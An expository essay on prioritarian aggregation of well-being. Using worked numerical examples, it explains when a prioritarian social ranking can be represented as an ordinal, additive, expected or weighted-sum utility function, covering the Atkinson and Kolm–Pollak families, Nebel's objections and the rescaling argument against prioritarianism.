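# Prioritarian aggregation of individual utilities, and whether it can be represented as a utility function

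## Distributions, social rankings and four meanings of "utility function"

Prioritarianism is the view in moral philosophy and welfare economics that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it. Utilitarianism, by contrast, adds up everyone's well-being, so a unit of benefit has the same weight whoever gets it. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit brought prioritarianism to prominence in a 1991 lecture and called it "the priority view". Economists already held this view before then. The philosopher John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, thinks it was popular enough among them to count as their standard account of the value of equality.

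Prioritarians disagree about how to give extra weight to the worse off. Some apply a function to each person's well-being that flattens out as well-being rises, then add up the results. Others weight people by their rank from worst off to best off, and others give the worst off absolute priority. Each of these is a rule for ranking states of society, and people often want to know whether following such a rule amounts to maximising a utility function. The answer depends on which of at least four meanings of "utility function" they have in mind.

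### Distributions and rankings

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives an example with three people, Able, Baker and Rick. Their well-being is (50, 100, 70) in one outcome and (54, 90, 70) in another. Each list is a *distribution*, which has one number per person for a fixed population. Moving from the first distribution to the second raises Able's well-being by 4, lowers Baker's by 10 and leaves Rick's unchanged.

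The numbers represent how well each person's whole life goes, and they must support four kinds of comparison, which Adler illustrates in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* (2024). Able is better off at 54 than at 50. A drop from 100 to 90 is worse for Baker than a drop from 70 to 65. Baker at 90 is better off than Able at 54. Baker's loss in falling from 100 to 90 is larger than Able's gain in rising from 50 to 54. The theory of well-being can be based on pleasant experiences, satisfied preferences or objective goods, as long as it allows comparisons between people. Some economists deny that such comparisons make sense. On their view, prioritarian aggregation is impossible because nobody can say who is worse off than whom.

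A *social ranking* orders all possible distributions from worse to better, with ties allowed. It is transitive, and it is complete, meaning that any two distributions can be compared. Completeness is a contestable simplification, but most of the literature assumes it.

A *social welfare function* turns each distribution into a single real number, with higher numbers for better distributions. The total is one such function: 220 against 214, so (50, 100, 70) wins. The well-being of the worst-off person is another: 50 against 54, so (54, 90, 70) wins. These two functions express different rankings. Two functions can also express the same one. The average, 73⅓ against 71⅓, can never disagree with the total while the population is fixed, and neither can the cube of the total. So a ranking is one thing and the formulas that represent it are another, and a feature of some formula need not be a feature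 of the ranking behind it. (Usage varies here. Adler applies the term "social welfare function" to the ranking rule itself.)

### Five axioms

Economists and philosophers sort social rankings by the axioms they satisfy. Five of these do most of the work.

Under *strong Pareto*, a distribution is better if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off, so (50, 100, 71) is better than (50, 100, 70). Ranking by the worst-off person alone violates strong Pareto because the minimum is 50 in both distributions, so it treats them as equally good. But it satisfies *weak Pareto*, which applies only when everyone gains.

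*Anonymity* makes names irrelevant. (50, 100, 70) and (100, 70, 50) are equally good.

The *Pigou–Dalton* axiom gives priority to the worse off. It requires that a distribution improve when a fixed amount of well-being moves from a better-off person to a worse-off person without loss, the gap between them shrinks, and nobody else is affected. For instance, moving 10 units from Baker to Able turns (50, 100, 70) into the better distribution (60, 90, 70). Utilitarianism fails the axiom because it ranks the two distributions equally, since both total 220. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity* (2026), which deals with infinite populations, requires the transfer to make things strictly better. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) requires only that it not make them worse. The utilitarian sum satisfies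 this weaker version, so only the strict version separates prioritarians from utilitarians.

Under *separability*, the ranking of two outcomes does not depend on the utility levels of people who are equally well off in both. Suppose (50, 100, 70) is better than (54, 90, 70), with Rick at 70 in both outcomes. Then (50, 100, 10) must be better than (54, 90, 10), because lowering Rick's utility equally in both outcomes cannot change how Able's and Baker's interests are weighed against each other. The axiom also applies to groups of unaffected people.

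*Continuity* rules out sudden reversals. If (50, 100, 70) is better than (54, 90, 70), then (50 − ε, 100 − ε, 70 − ε) is also better than (54, 90, 70) for small enough ε. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that hardly anyone has moral feelings about this axiom by itself. However, it matters a great deal for whether a ranking has a numerical representation.

### Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility

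Everything so far concerns outcomes that are certain. A *prospect* assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and each state has a probability. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive numbers from a person's ranking of prospects.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This order doesn't show how far apart the three are. So we offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok for sure. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is ¾, and we assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, then Bangkok must get ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾. These numbers are her von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities, and ranking prospects by their expected utility gives the same order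 as her preferences.

The starting values 0 and 1 were arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5 instead, Bangkok gets 4, and each new number is four times the old one plus one. Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant never changes a ranking by expected value, but other changes can. For example, squaring the original numbers lowers Bangkok to 9/16 but leaves the lottery's expected value at 3/4, so the lottery now ranks above Bangkok, although she is indifferent between them. Her preferences therefore fix a vNM utility only up to scale and zero point. They do fix the ratios of differences, so on every admissible scale Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

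A ranking of prospects yields such a function only if it is complete and transitive and satisfies two further conditions, continuity and *independence*. Continuity here concerns probabilities rather than well-being, and requires that if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, then, for any C, a lottery that gives B with probability *p* and C otherwise is at least as good as one that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise. The ranking of two prospects therefore doesn't depend on what they have in common, much as a separable social ranking doesn't depend on the well-being of unaffected people.

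Independence looks hard to deny in the abstract, but people often violate it. The best-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In one version, one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn. The first option pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn. The second pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people choose the sure $2,400. But if tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the option with the $2,500 prize. The only payoffs that changed are ones the two options share, so no assignment of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility.

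### Why a vNM utility is not a well-being number

Economists use the word "utility" both for a vNM utility function, which describes how an agent ranks prospects or chooses among them, and for a well-being number, which describes how well a person's life goes. Broome blames this double use for a long series of mistakes.

VNM utility and well-being can differ because people sometimes prefer what is worse for them. If someone ranks prospects strictly by how good they are for her, her vNM utilities and her well-being agree about which outcomes are better. They may still disagree about how much better, as Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* when setting out the standard objection to equating the two. In Broome's example, the goodness of a day is the number of hours spent thinking about philosophy. One hour for certain then has the same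 expected well-being as an even chance of two hours or none. But if risk to well-being is itself bad, the certain hour is better, and the vNM function must be concave in well-being to reflect this. The square root, for example, gives the certain hour 1 and the gamble about 0.71. Bernoulli's hypothesis is the assumption that the vNM function is linear in well-being, so that the two are the same except for scale and zero point. The vNM theorem does not support this assumption. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951 that one could just as well square the vNM scale and say that the person maximises the expected value of the square root.

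People's vNM utilities also don't determine which of them is better off. Two travellers may both put Bangkok ¾ of the way from Amsterdam, their worst option, to Cardiff, their best. Their vNM utilities are then identical, even if one would love Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives. And someone with Allais's pattern of choices has no vNM utility function, though her life can still go well or badly.

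### Four questions in one

With these pieces in place, "can the rule be represented as a utility function?" splits into four tests.

The *ordinal test* is the least demanding. A social ranking passes if there is a real-valued function W such that W(x) > W(y) exactly when x is better than y. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, define a utility function for a preference relation this way, without reference to sums or probabilities. If there were only finitely many distributions, every social ranking would pass, because we could number the distributions from worst to best, giving ties the same number. But well-being can vary by degrees, so there are infinitely many distributions, and no real-valued function can represent some orderings of an infinite set. Broome warns that this is true of some orderings with lexical features, in which one consideration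 takes absolute precedence over another.

The *additive test* asks for a social welfare function with one term per person:

W = v₁(w₁) + v₂(w₂) + … + vₙ(wₙ)

where wᵢ is person i's well-being and the term vᵢ depends on nothing else. What counts is whether some function of this form gives the ranking, whatever formula someone first wrote down. Multiplying people's well-being together (when all the numbers are positive) does not look like a sum. Take logarithms, however, and the product becomes log w₁ + log w₂ + … + log wₙ, which ranks every distribution the same way. So the product passes.

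Broome uses as an illustration a rule that multiplies people's well-being in pairs and adds the products. For three people, that is w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃. If the third person is at 1, the rule ranks (4, 4, 1) above (1, 9, 1), by 24 to 19. If the third person is at 10, it ranks (1, 9, 10) above (4, 4, 10), by 109 to 96. The ranking therefore depends on the well-being of someone who is unaffected by the choice, which violates separability. A sum with one term per person always satisfies separability, so this rule cannot be rewritten as such a sum. Conversely, continuity and separability together guarantee an additive representation, provided that the well-being of at least three people makes a difference. The classic source for this theorem is Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960).

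A ranking of risky prospects passes the *expectational test* if it orders them by the expected value of some function of outcomes. A social ranking of distributions alone cannot settle whether the test is passed, because it contains no information about prospects and is compatible with many ways of handling risk. Suppose the choice is between a certain total well-being of 100 and an even chance of a total of 150 or 0. A planner who maximises the expected total chooses certainty, 100 to 75, while one who maximises the expected square of the total chooses the gamble, 11,250 to 10,000. As long as totals are not negative, the two planners rank sure distributions identically. Both of their rankings of prospects pass the test, but with different functions. A ranking of prospects that violates independence fails, even if the underlying ranking of distributions is orderly.

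Last comes the *weighted-sum test*, which asks whether the function whose expected value ranks prospects has the form

V = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

where each uᵢ is person i's own vNM utility and each weight aᵢ is positive. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under conditions many people find hard to reject, it must. The weights need careful handling. Since each person's utility scale is arbitrary, multiplying u₂ by ten and dividing a₂ by ten leaves V unchanged, so equal weights do not mean equal treatment unless something else puts the scales on a common footing.

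A rule that passes the weighted-sum test also passes the expectational and ordinal tests. It also passes the additive test if each person's utility depends only on their own well-being. The converse implications do not hold. For example, ranking prospects by the expected value of Broome's pairwise products passes the ordinal and expectational tests but fails the additive one.

Even a utilitarian can fail the weighted-sum test. Suppose a planner ranks prospects by expected total well-being, while each person's vNM utility is the square root of that person's well-being. The planner must choose between a certain well-being of 1 for everyone and a gamble with an even chance of giving everyone 2.2 or everyone 0. The planner prefers the gamble because its expected well-being is 1.1 per person. Every individual prefers the certainty because it has a utility of 1, while the gamble's expected utility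 is only about 0.74. No positive weights on those utilities could produce the planner's choice, although the planner's rule passes the ordinal, additive and expectational tests.

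## Adding up a concave function of well-being

The standard prioritarian rule passes the additive test by construction. It gives each distribution the score

W = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

where g is a strictly increasing and strictly concave function, the same one for everybody. Strictly increasing means that a higher level of well-being gets a higher value. Strictly concave means that the graph of g bends over, so that between any two levels the curve runs above the straight line joining its end points. The square root and the logarithm both have this shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "prioritarianism" for rankings by such a sum. On that usage the word names a whole family of rankings, because different choices of g can rank the same distributions differently.

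The Pigou–Dalton axiom follows from concavity in two lines. Suppose one person is at level a, another is at a higher level b, and an amount t moves from the second to the first. The gap shrinks as long as t is smaller than b − a, and then both new levels, a + t and b − t, lie between the old ones. Write p for the fraction t/(b − a). Then a + t lies a fraction p of the way up from a to b, and b − t lies the same fraction of the way down from b to a. Since the curve runs above the straight line,

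g(a + t) > (1 − p)g(a) + p·g(b)

g(b − t) > p·g(a) + (1 − p)g(b)

The right-hand sides add up to g(a) + g(b), so the transfer raises the sum. For instance, moving 10 units from Baker to Able in (50, 100, 70) raises the sum of the square roots of their levels from 17.07 to 17.23. If g were a straight line, both inequalities would be equalities and the transfer would make no difference, as utilitarians believe.

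The other axioms follow more easily. The sum satisfies strong Pareto because g is increasing, and anonymity because g is the same for everyone. It satisfies separability because the terms of unaffected people cancel, as they do in any sum with one term per person. Continuity follows because a concave function has no jumps in the interior of its domain.

### Parfit's priority view

Philosophers arrived at the rule differently. Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the published text of the 1991 lecture, starts from a case of Thomas Nagel's and gives no formula. Nagel imagines that he has two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful handicap. In the city the second child could get special treatment. In a suburb the first child would flourish, gaining substantially more than the second would from the city. Nagel thinks it more urgent to benefit the second child, though he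 allows that other considerations might outweigh this. Parfit puts the children's well-being at (20, 10) in the city and (25, 9) in the suburb.

For the case to test anything, a unit must be the same size of benefit at every level, so Parfit stipulates that a person who rises from 99 to 100 benefits as much as one who rises from 9 to 10. The units cannot be units of money, because money usually does more good to people who have little of it. Utilitarians already favour transfers to the poor for that reason. The priority view also favours the worse-off person when the benefit to them is no larger, and sometimes when it is smaller. Parfit compares the diminishing marginal utility of resources with the diminishing marginal moral importance of utility. The claim about resources is an empirical generalisation with exceptions, since some resources do more good to people who are already well off.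 The moral claim has no exceptions, because it does not depend on the size of anyone's benefit.

"Worse off" invites the question "than whom?", and Parfit's answer is an analogy with altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe. They are higher up than other people, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, a benefit to someone at a low level matters more because of that level, and would matter just as much if nobody were better off. The prioritarian sum has this feature. How much a small benefit adds to the score depends on the slope of g at the recipient's own level, and nobody else's level enters into it. (Under a rule that weights people by rank, it does.)

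Parfit's remarks don't fully determine the formula. Adler and Norheim, in their *Introduction* (2022) to the volume *Prioritarianism in Practice*, find strong Pareto, Pigou–Dalton and separability in the lecture, but add that the sum requires measurable well-being, a complete ranking, anonymity and continuity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the phrase about marginal moral importance supports continuity, since talk of margins presupposes a smooth function, but a single phrase is weak evidence. Completeness is also in tension with Parfit's view that differences in well-being are imprecise and that figures like 20 and 9 only suggest precision.

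Nor does the priority view settle how much priority the worse off should get. Parfit leaves that to judgement, and in Nagel's case the answer depends on it:

| g(w) | City (20, 10) | Suburb (25, 9) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| w (utilitarian) | 30 | 34 | Suburb |
| √w | 7.63 | 8.00 | Suburb |
| log w | 5.30 | 5.42 | Suburb |
| −1/w | −0.1500 | −0.1511 | City |

So a prioritarian can side with the utilitarian here, because the first child stands to gain five times as much as the second, and moderate priority to the worse off does not outweigh that difference. Under the logarithm, equal proportional gains count equally, so the first child's rise from 20 to 25, a gain of 25 per cent, counts for more than the second child's rise from 9 to 10, a gain of 11 per cent. With −1/w the city comes out slightly ahead, but anyone who shares Parfit's doubts about precision should put little weight on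 so small a difference.

### The Atkinson and Kolm–Pollak families

All the concave functions in the table belong to the Atkinson family, after the economist Anthony Atkinson, who used it to measure inequality. It has one parameter, γ, which can be any positive number:

g(w) = w^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ) if γ ≠ 1

g(w) = log w if γ = 1

With γ = ½, g(w) is 2√w, and with γ = 2 it is −1/w. Dividing by 1 − γ keeps g increasing when the exponent, 1 − γ, is negative.

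The slope of g at level w is w^(−γ). A small gain to someone at 10 therefore counts 2^γ times as much as the same gain to someone at 20. That is about 1.4 times for the square root, twice for the logarithm and four times for −1/w. The same figures apply to people at 50 and 100, because only the ratio of the two levels matters. The ranking approaches utilitarianism as γ approaches 0, and approaches leximin, which gives the worse off absolute priority, as γ grows. For any two distributions, a large enough γ gives the same ranking as leximin, but no single γ does so for every pair. In Nagel's case, the higher-ranked option switches from the suburb to the city when γ is about 1.88.

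It is hard to have intuitions about γ directly, but a thought experiment helps. If everyone is at 100, how large a loss to one person would be acceptable so that another could gain without limit? With γ = 2, the value −1/w rises towards 0 as w grows but never reaches it, so even an infinite gain adds no more than 1/100 to the score. The loss must lower the score by less than that, so the person who bears it must stay above 50. With γ = 3, they must stay above about 71. But with γ = 1 or less, g has no upper bound, and a large enough gain to one person can justify taking almost everything from another. People who find this intolerable have a reason to want γ above 1, even though the logarithm (γ = 1) already looks fairly egalitarian when the benefits at stake are small.

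The other well-known family, named after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, uses exponentials:

g(w) = −e^(−αw), with α > 0

Here priority depends on the difference between two people's levels. If one person is d units below another, a small gain to the worse-off person counts e^(αd) times as much as the same gain to the other. With α = 0.1 and a gap of 10 units, the factor is about 2.7, whether the two are at 10 and 20 or at 90 and 100. A larger α gives more priority to the worse off. In the thought experiment with the unlimited gain, nobody may lose more than about 7 units when α = 0.1, whatever level everyone starts from.

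Doubling everyone's well-being does not change an Atkinson ranking, because it multiplies the sum by the positive constant 2^(1 − γ) or, in the logarithmic case, adds a constant. Adding the same amount c to everyone's well-being does not change a Kolm–Pollak ranking, because it multiplies the sum by e^(−αc). Neither family has the other's property. Suppose that both of Nagel's children were 100 units better off wherever they lived, at (120, 110) in the city and (125, 109) in the suburb. Under −1/w the suburb would now be better, because the ratios between the levels are much closer to 1. A Kolm–Pollak sum would rank the two places as it did before. Someone who thinks that priority matters most among people who are badly off in absolute terms will probably prefer the Atkinson family on this point.

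Only a linear function has both properties, and adding up a linear function of well-being gives the utilitarian ranking. Prioritarianism therefore requires more from the measurement of well-being. Comparisons of levels and differences do not fix the zero point or unit of well-being, and utilitarians need neither for a fixed population. An Atkinson sum needs a meaningful zero, because ratios of well-being are meaningless without one. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, list the choice of such a ratio scale among the distinctive normative choices that prioritarians face when they evaluate climate policy.

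A natural candidate for zero is a life that is neither worth living nor worth not living. A life of unrelieved suffering then falls below zero, where the Atkinson functions break down in several ways, which Nebel (2021) describes in *Utils and Shmutils*. The square root and the logarithm of a negative number are undefined, so one such life leaves the whole sum undefined. With γ = 3, g falls as a negative w rises, so the rule favours making miserable people more miserable. With γ = ⅔, g is convex below zero, so the rule favours transfers from the more miserable to the less miserable.

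Setting zero at the lowest level that occurs in any available option does not help either, as Nebel shows with an example. Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and we can give each of them 1 unit of well-being or give Bob alone 3. Counting from their present level, the options are (1, 1) and (0, 3), and under the square root the first is better, with a total of 2 against 1.73. Now add a third option that would make each of them 100 units worse off. Counting from this new minimum, the first two options become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and the second is now slightly better, so adding an option that nobody would choose has reversed their ranking.

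The difficulty goes beyond Atkinson's formula. Nebel proves that no prioritarian rule can cover both positive and negative well-being and also keep its ranking when everyone's number doubles. We can set g(0) = 0 and find a negative level −v whose badness exactly offsets the goodness of level 1, so that g(1) + g(−v) = 0. Two people at 1 and −v are then as good as two people at 0. If doubling preserves the ranking, two people at 2 and −2v must also be as good as two people at 0, so g(2) + g(−2v) = 0. But because g is concave, g(2) is less than twice g(1) and g(−2v) is less than twice g(−v), so g(2) + g(−2v) is negative.

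Defenders of the doubling condition, including Adler, argue that a ranking should not depend on the unit of measurement. A Kolm–Pollak sum with α = 0.1 puts Nagel's suburb first, but if we measure in units half as large, every number doubles and the same formula puts the city first. Nebel replies that g should apply to quantities with a unit attached, such as 2 utils, where a util is some chosen unit of well-being. Then α is 0.1 per util, which becomes 0.05 per half-util, and the ranking stays the same. Nothing in the logic of measurement requires the ranking to stay the same if the children's well-being really doubles. I think this reply is right, since a physicist would treat a decay constant in the same way. But it only removes the main argument for the Atkinson family, and doesn't give us a reason to choose any other g.

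### The equally distributed equivalent

A total of 7.63 square-root units is hard to interpret, so economists convert scores back into well-being by asking what level, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the given distribution. This level is called the *equally distributed equivalent*. For a prioritarian sum, we find it by averaging the g-values and then applying the inverse of g.

Suppose g is the square root and two people have well-being levels of 80 and 20. Since (√80 + √20)/2 = √45, (80, 20) is exactly as good as (45, 45). The average level in (80, 20) is 50, so a planner with this g would give up to 5 units per person to remove the inequality. The equal level that is as good as (80, 20) is 40 if g is the logarithm and 32 if g is −1/w.

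Distributions with higher equivalents are better, so the equivalent is itself a social welfare function that represents the same ranking as the sum. An equivalent also exists for many rankings that cannot be represented by a sum. An equal distribution at the worst-off person's level is no better than the original distribution, and one at the best-off person's level is no worse. If the ranking is continuous, then as the common level rises from the first to the second, it must reach a point where the equal distribution and the original are equally good. Weak Pareto ensures that there is only one such point. Every continuous ranking that satisfies weak Pareto therefore passes the ordinal test.

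Because (80, 20) and (45, 45) have the same sum of g-values, replacing one with the other in a larger population makes the distribution neither better nor worse, whatever the well-being of everyone else.

### When a ranking must be a sum

The axioms also imply the formula. By a theorem of Debreu and the economist W. M. Gorman, a ranking that satisfies continuity and separability can be represented by a sum of terms vᵢ, one for each person, if at least three people count and each person's well-being can take any value in some interval. Strong Pareto makes these terms increasing, anonymity lets them be the same function for everyone, and Pigou–Dalton makes that function strictly concave. Anyone who accepts all five axioms is therefore committed to a prioritarian sum.

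Anonymity implies that having Able at a and Baker at b is as good as having Able at b and Baker at a. Hence v₁(a) + v₂(b) = v₁(b) + v₂(a), so v₁ and v₂ differ by the same amount at every level. This constant doesn't affect comparisons, so we can drop it and write g for both functions. If two people are at different levels a and b, moving half the gap from the better off to the worse off puts both at the midpoint. Pigou–Dalton implies that this is better, so twice the value of g at the midpoint exceeds g(a) + g(b). A continuous function with this property at every pair of different levels is strictly concave.

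The hard part is getting a sum in the first place. Suppose we know only which distributions a planner finds equally good, and we want to recover g. We can use a rise in Baker's well-being from 10 to 20 as a yardstick. If Able starts at 10, Able must rise to 20 for the improvement to be as good as Baker's. Suppose that from 20 Able must rise to 40, and from 40 to 80. Each of these three steps is worth the same rise of Baker's, so we give them equal increases in g, with g(10) = 0, g(20) = 1, g(40) = 2 and g(80) = 3. This planner's g is logarithmic, going up by 1 each time well-being doubles. A smaller yardstick gives points in between, and continuity determines the rest.

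This works only if steps that are equal by Baker's yardstick are also equal by anyone else's. Suppose some rise in Rick's well-being is worth the same as Able's first step, from 10 to 20. Baker's rise is worth that step too, so the two rises are equally good when Able is at 10. By separability, they are still equally good when Able is at 20, because Able's level is the same on both sides of the comparison. When Able is at 20, Baker's rise is worth Able's second step, from 20 to 40. Rick's rise is therefore worth the second step as well, so Able's two steps are also equal by Rick's yardstick.

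The argument needs a third person, Rick, because separability adds nothing to strong Pareto when there are only two people. If one of them is unaffected, strong Pareto already ranks the outcomes by the other's well-being. Some two-person rankings satisfy all five axioms but cannot be represented by a sum g(w₁) + g(w₂). One example ranks pairs of positive levels by w₁ + w₂ + √(w₁w₂). Under this rule, when one person is at 1 and the other at 4, a small gain to the first counts 1.6 times as much as the same gain to the second. The factor is also 1.6 for people at 4 and 16. If a sum represented the ranking, these factors would be ratios of the slopes of g, so the factor for people at 1 and 16 would be 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56, but it is 2.67.

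With only two people, then, we need a further condition in place of the third person. If (p, s) is as good as (q, r), and (q, t) is as good as (u, s), then (p, t) must be as good as (u, r). Any sum satisfies this, since we can add the two equations and cancel the terms for q and s. The general theory of additive utilities has the same trade-off. The results in *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* require two sufficiently flexible components if we assume a cancellation axiom of this kind, and three if we assume only independence, the counterpart of separability.

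Debreu's proof is geometric. On a graph with one person's well-being on the horizontal axis and another's on the vertical axis, draw a curve through each set of equally good pairs. An additive representation exists if we can stretch and squeeze the two axes until all these curves become parallel straight lines. For example, the product rule's curves are hyperbolas, which become parallel straight lines when both axes are logarithmic. The core of the proof is a result about when three families of curves in a plane can be transformed into three families of parallel straight lines. Here the three families are the verticals, the horizontals and the curves of equal goodness. G. Thomsen first proved this result under stronger assumptions.

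In constructing g, we chose only where to put 0 and which step to count as 1, and the planner's judgements fixed everything else. So if two functions g and h give the same ranking when summed, then h = cg + k for some positive c and some constant k. A vNM utility is unique to the same degree, but here we used trade-offs between people instead of lotteries. Ratios of differences in g are therefore meaningful, because they don't depend on the choice of c and k. Under −1/w, for example, the second child's rise from 9 to 10 counts 1.11 times as much as the first child's rise from 20 to 25. Any increasing transformation of the total score W preserves the ranking, just as the utilitarian total could be cubed. Whether g(w) can be treated as the person's real utility is a separate dispute.

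### Total well-being minus inequality

Even when g is essentially unique, the same ranking can also be represented in a quite different form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a "Decomposition Theorem" that any ranking satisfying Pigou–Dalton, continuity, strong Pareto and anonymity ranks distributions by total well-being minus some measure of inequality. One such measure, for n people, is the total minus n times the equally distributed equivalent. For (80, 20) under the square root, the total is 100 and twice the equivalent is 90, so inequality is 10. This measure is zero when everyone is at the same level, and it falls whenever well-being moves from a better-off to a worse-off person in the Pigou–Dalton way, because the transfer leaves the total unchanged and raises the equivalent.

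Applied to Nagel's children with g = −1/w, this gives the city a total well-being of 30 and an inequality of 3.33, and the suburb a total of 34 and an inequality of 7.53. The suburb has 4 more units of well-being but about 4.2 more units of inequality, so the city is slightly better. The verdict is the same as before, but the reasoning now sounds like that of an egalitarian who weighs the gap between the children against their total well-being.

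We therefore cannot infer from the ranking alone why someone accepts it. An egalitarian can defend a Pigou–Dalton transfer because it reduces inequality without lowering total well-being. Parfit defends it because the benefit matters more at the lower level, whether or not anyone else is better off. Adler defends it by appeal to the claims that people have on outcomes. Suppose a transfer would take some well-being from Iris and give the same amount to Juan, who is worse off. Iris has a claim against the transfer and Juan has a claim in favour of it. They have equally much at stake, so if levels of well-being affect the strength of claims at all, Juan's claim is stronger.

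Adler and Norheim nevertheless distinguish egalitarian from prioritarian rankings by separability, which they take egalitarians to reject. Many egalitarians do reject it, and combining a typical measure of inequality with the total will violate it. But the decomposition shows that egalitarians need not reject it, since one who used the measure just described would rank every distribution exactly as a prioritarian does. Such an egalitarian would have to explain why the badness of inequality takes a form that, when subtracted from the total, makes the levels of unaffected people irrelevant to every comparison. A prioritarian of Parfit's kind needs no such explanation, because on that view those levels are irrelevant from the start.

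## Whether a prioritarian sum is utilitarianism with rescaled utilities

Some critics think that prioritarians and utilitarians differ only in how they number well-being. Suppose a prioritarian who uses the square root for g compares two distributions, (64, 36) and (100, 9). The square roots add up to 14 in the first and 13 in the second, so the first is better, although its total well-being is lower (100 against 109). A critic proposes to call the square roots the two people's utilities. The distributions become (8, 6) and (10, 3), and adding these utilities gives 14 and 13. The prioritarian seems to have become a utilitarian without changing how they rank any distributions.

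### The rescaling argument

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A prioritarian ranks distributions by g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ).
2. For every person and outcome, we can define a new number w* = g(w).
3. The prioritarian therefore ranks distributions by w₁* + … + wₙ*.
4. The new numbers measure well-being just as well as the old ones.
5. Anyone who ranks distributions by a plain sum of numbers that measure well-being is a utilitarian.
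6. So the prioritarian is a utilitarian.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates this line of thought with Broome. Steps 1 to 3 are beyond dispute and work for any g, so every prioritarian ranking is the same as the ranking by a plain sum of some set of numbers.

Step 4 is the weak point, though it has some support. Because g is increasing, the new numbers give the same rankings as the old ones, both of outcomes for a person and of people by how well off they are. If well-being involved only such comparisons of level, we would have no reason to prefer one scale to the other. But then the argument would also work in reverse. If a utilitarian adds up w, and we define a new number as the square of w, she is now adding up the square roots of the new numbers, which makes her a prioritarian. If we define the new number as the square root of w instead, she is adding up squares, and so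 giving priority to the better off. On a purely ordinal view of well-being, then, there is no fact about whether someone is a utilitarian or a prioritarian.

The scales disagree about differences. Moving from (100, 9) to (64, 36) takes 36 units from the first person and gives the second 27. On the new scale, the loss is 2 and the gain is 3. So if there is a fact about which person has more at stake, at most one of the scales is right, and we cannot choose between them by checking which one makes our moral ranking a sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this reply on the prioritarian's behalf, arguing that an account of well-being and its scale should be plausible on their own and not "rigged" to fit the moral ranking.

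This is a good reply to the argument as it stands, but the prioritarian still has to explain what determines w. Parfit stipulated that a unit is the same size of benefit at every level, but did not say what would make it so. The uniqueness of g doesn't explain this either, because a planner's trade-offs between people determine only the numbers g(w).

### Where a scale of well-being could come from

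The most direct source is judgements about which of two changes is the greater improvement for someone. Franz Alt worked out the mathematics in 1936. Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, gives a modern version with three conditions on the ranking of changes. First, the ranking must be continuous. Second, if x is at least as good as y, then going from any z to x must be at least as great an improvement as going from z to y. Third, the ranking must satisfy a crossover condition: if the step from y to x equals the step from w to z, then the step from z to x equals the step from w to y, just as x − y = z − w implies x − z = y − w. When the possible outcomes form a suitable continuum, these conditions guarantee that outcomes can be assigned numbers whose differences match the ranking of changes, and these numbers are unique up to the choice of unit and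 zero point.

In practice we would build the scale by halving. We give a good life the number 1 and a neutral life 0. A life gets ½ if moving from the neutral life to that life is as great an improvement as moving from that life to the good one. Further halvings give ¼, ¾ and so on. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) call this the most general way to make well-being quantitative, because it puts no substantive constraints on well-being. They list several other ways, most of which assume something that a prioritarian or someone else will dispute.

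The person trade-off, which health economists use, has this problem in its worst form. It gives a state the value 1/n if having n people in that state and one in the neutral state is as good as having n people in the neutral state and one in the good state. Suppose the good state is at 100 and the neutral one at 0. For our square-root prioritarian, two people at 25 and one at 0 are exactly as good as two at 0 and one at 100, since the square roots add up to 10 in both cases. So the state at 25 gets the value ½, although it lies only a quarter of the way up. The method measures g(w) but treats the result as well-being. Anyone who measures well-being this way will find that all prioritarians are utilitarians, because the method assumes that moral value is a sum of well-being.

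Health economists also measure utility with time trade-offs. A state gets a utility of 1/n if n years in it are as good for a person as one year in the good state. This method involves no trade-offs between people, but it assumes that each extra year in a given state adds the same amount of utility. Otsuka, in *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, finds it more plausible that extra years eventually add less, and notes that researchers usually estimate the rate of decline by asking people about risky prospects. So the best form of the method, which allows for this decline, depends on attitudes to risk.

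Hedonists might count just-noticeable increments of pleasure, or measure the firing of neurons. But they would then have to assume that every noticeable step is worth the same to everyone, or that the same physiological change always has the same effect on well-being. Otsuka doubts that even equally painful headaches are equally bad for people, because it may be rational to care more about relieving a headache when one's life is going badly.

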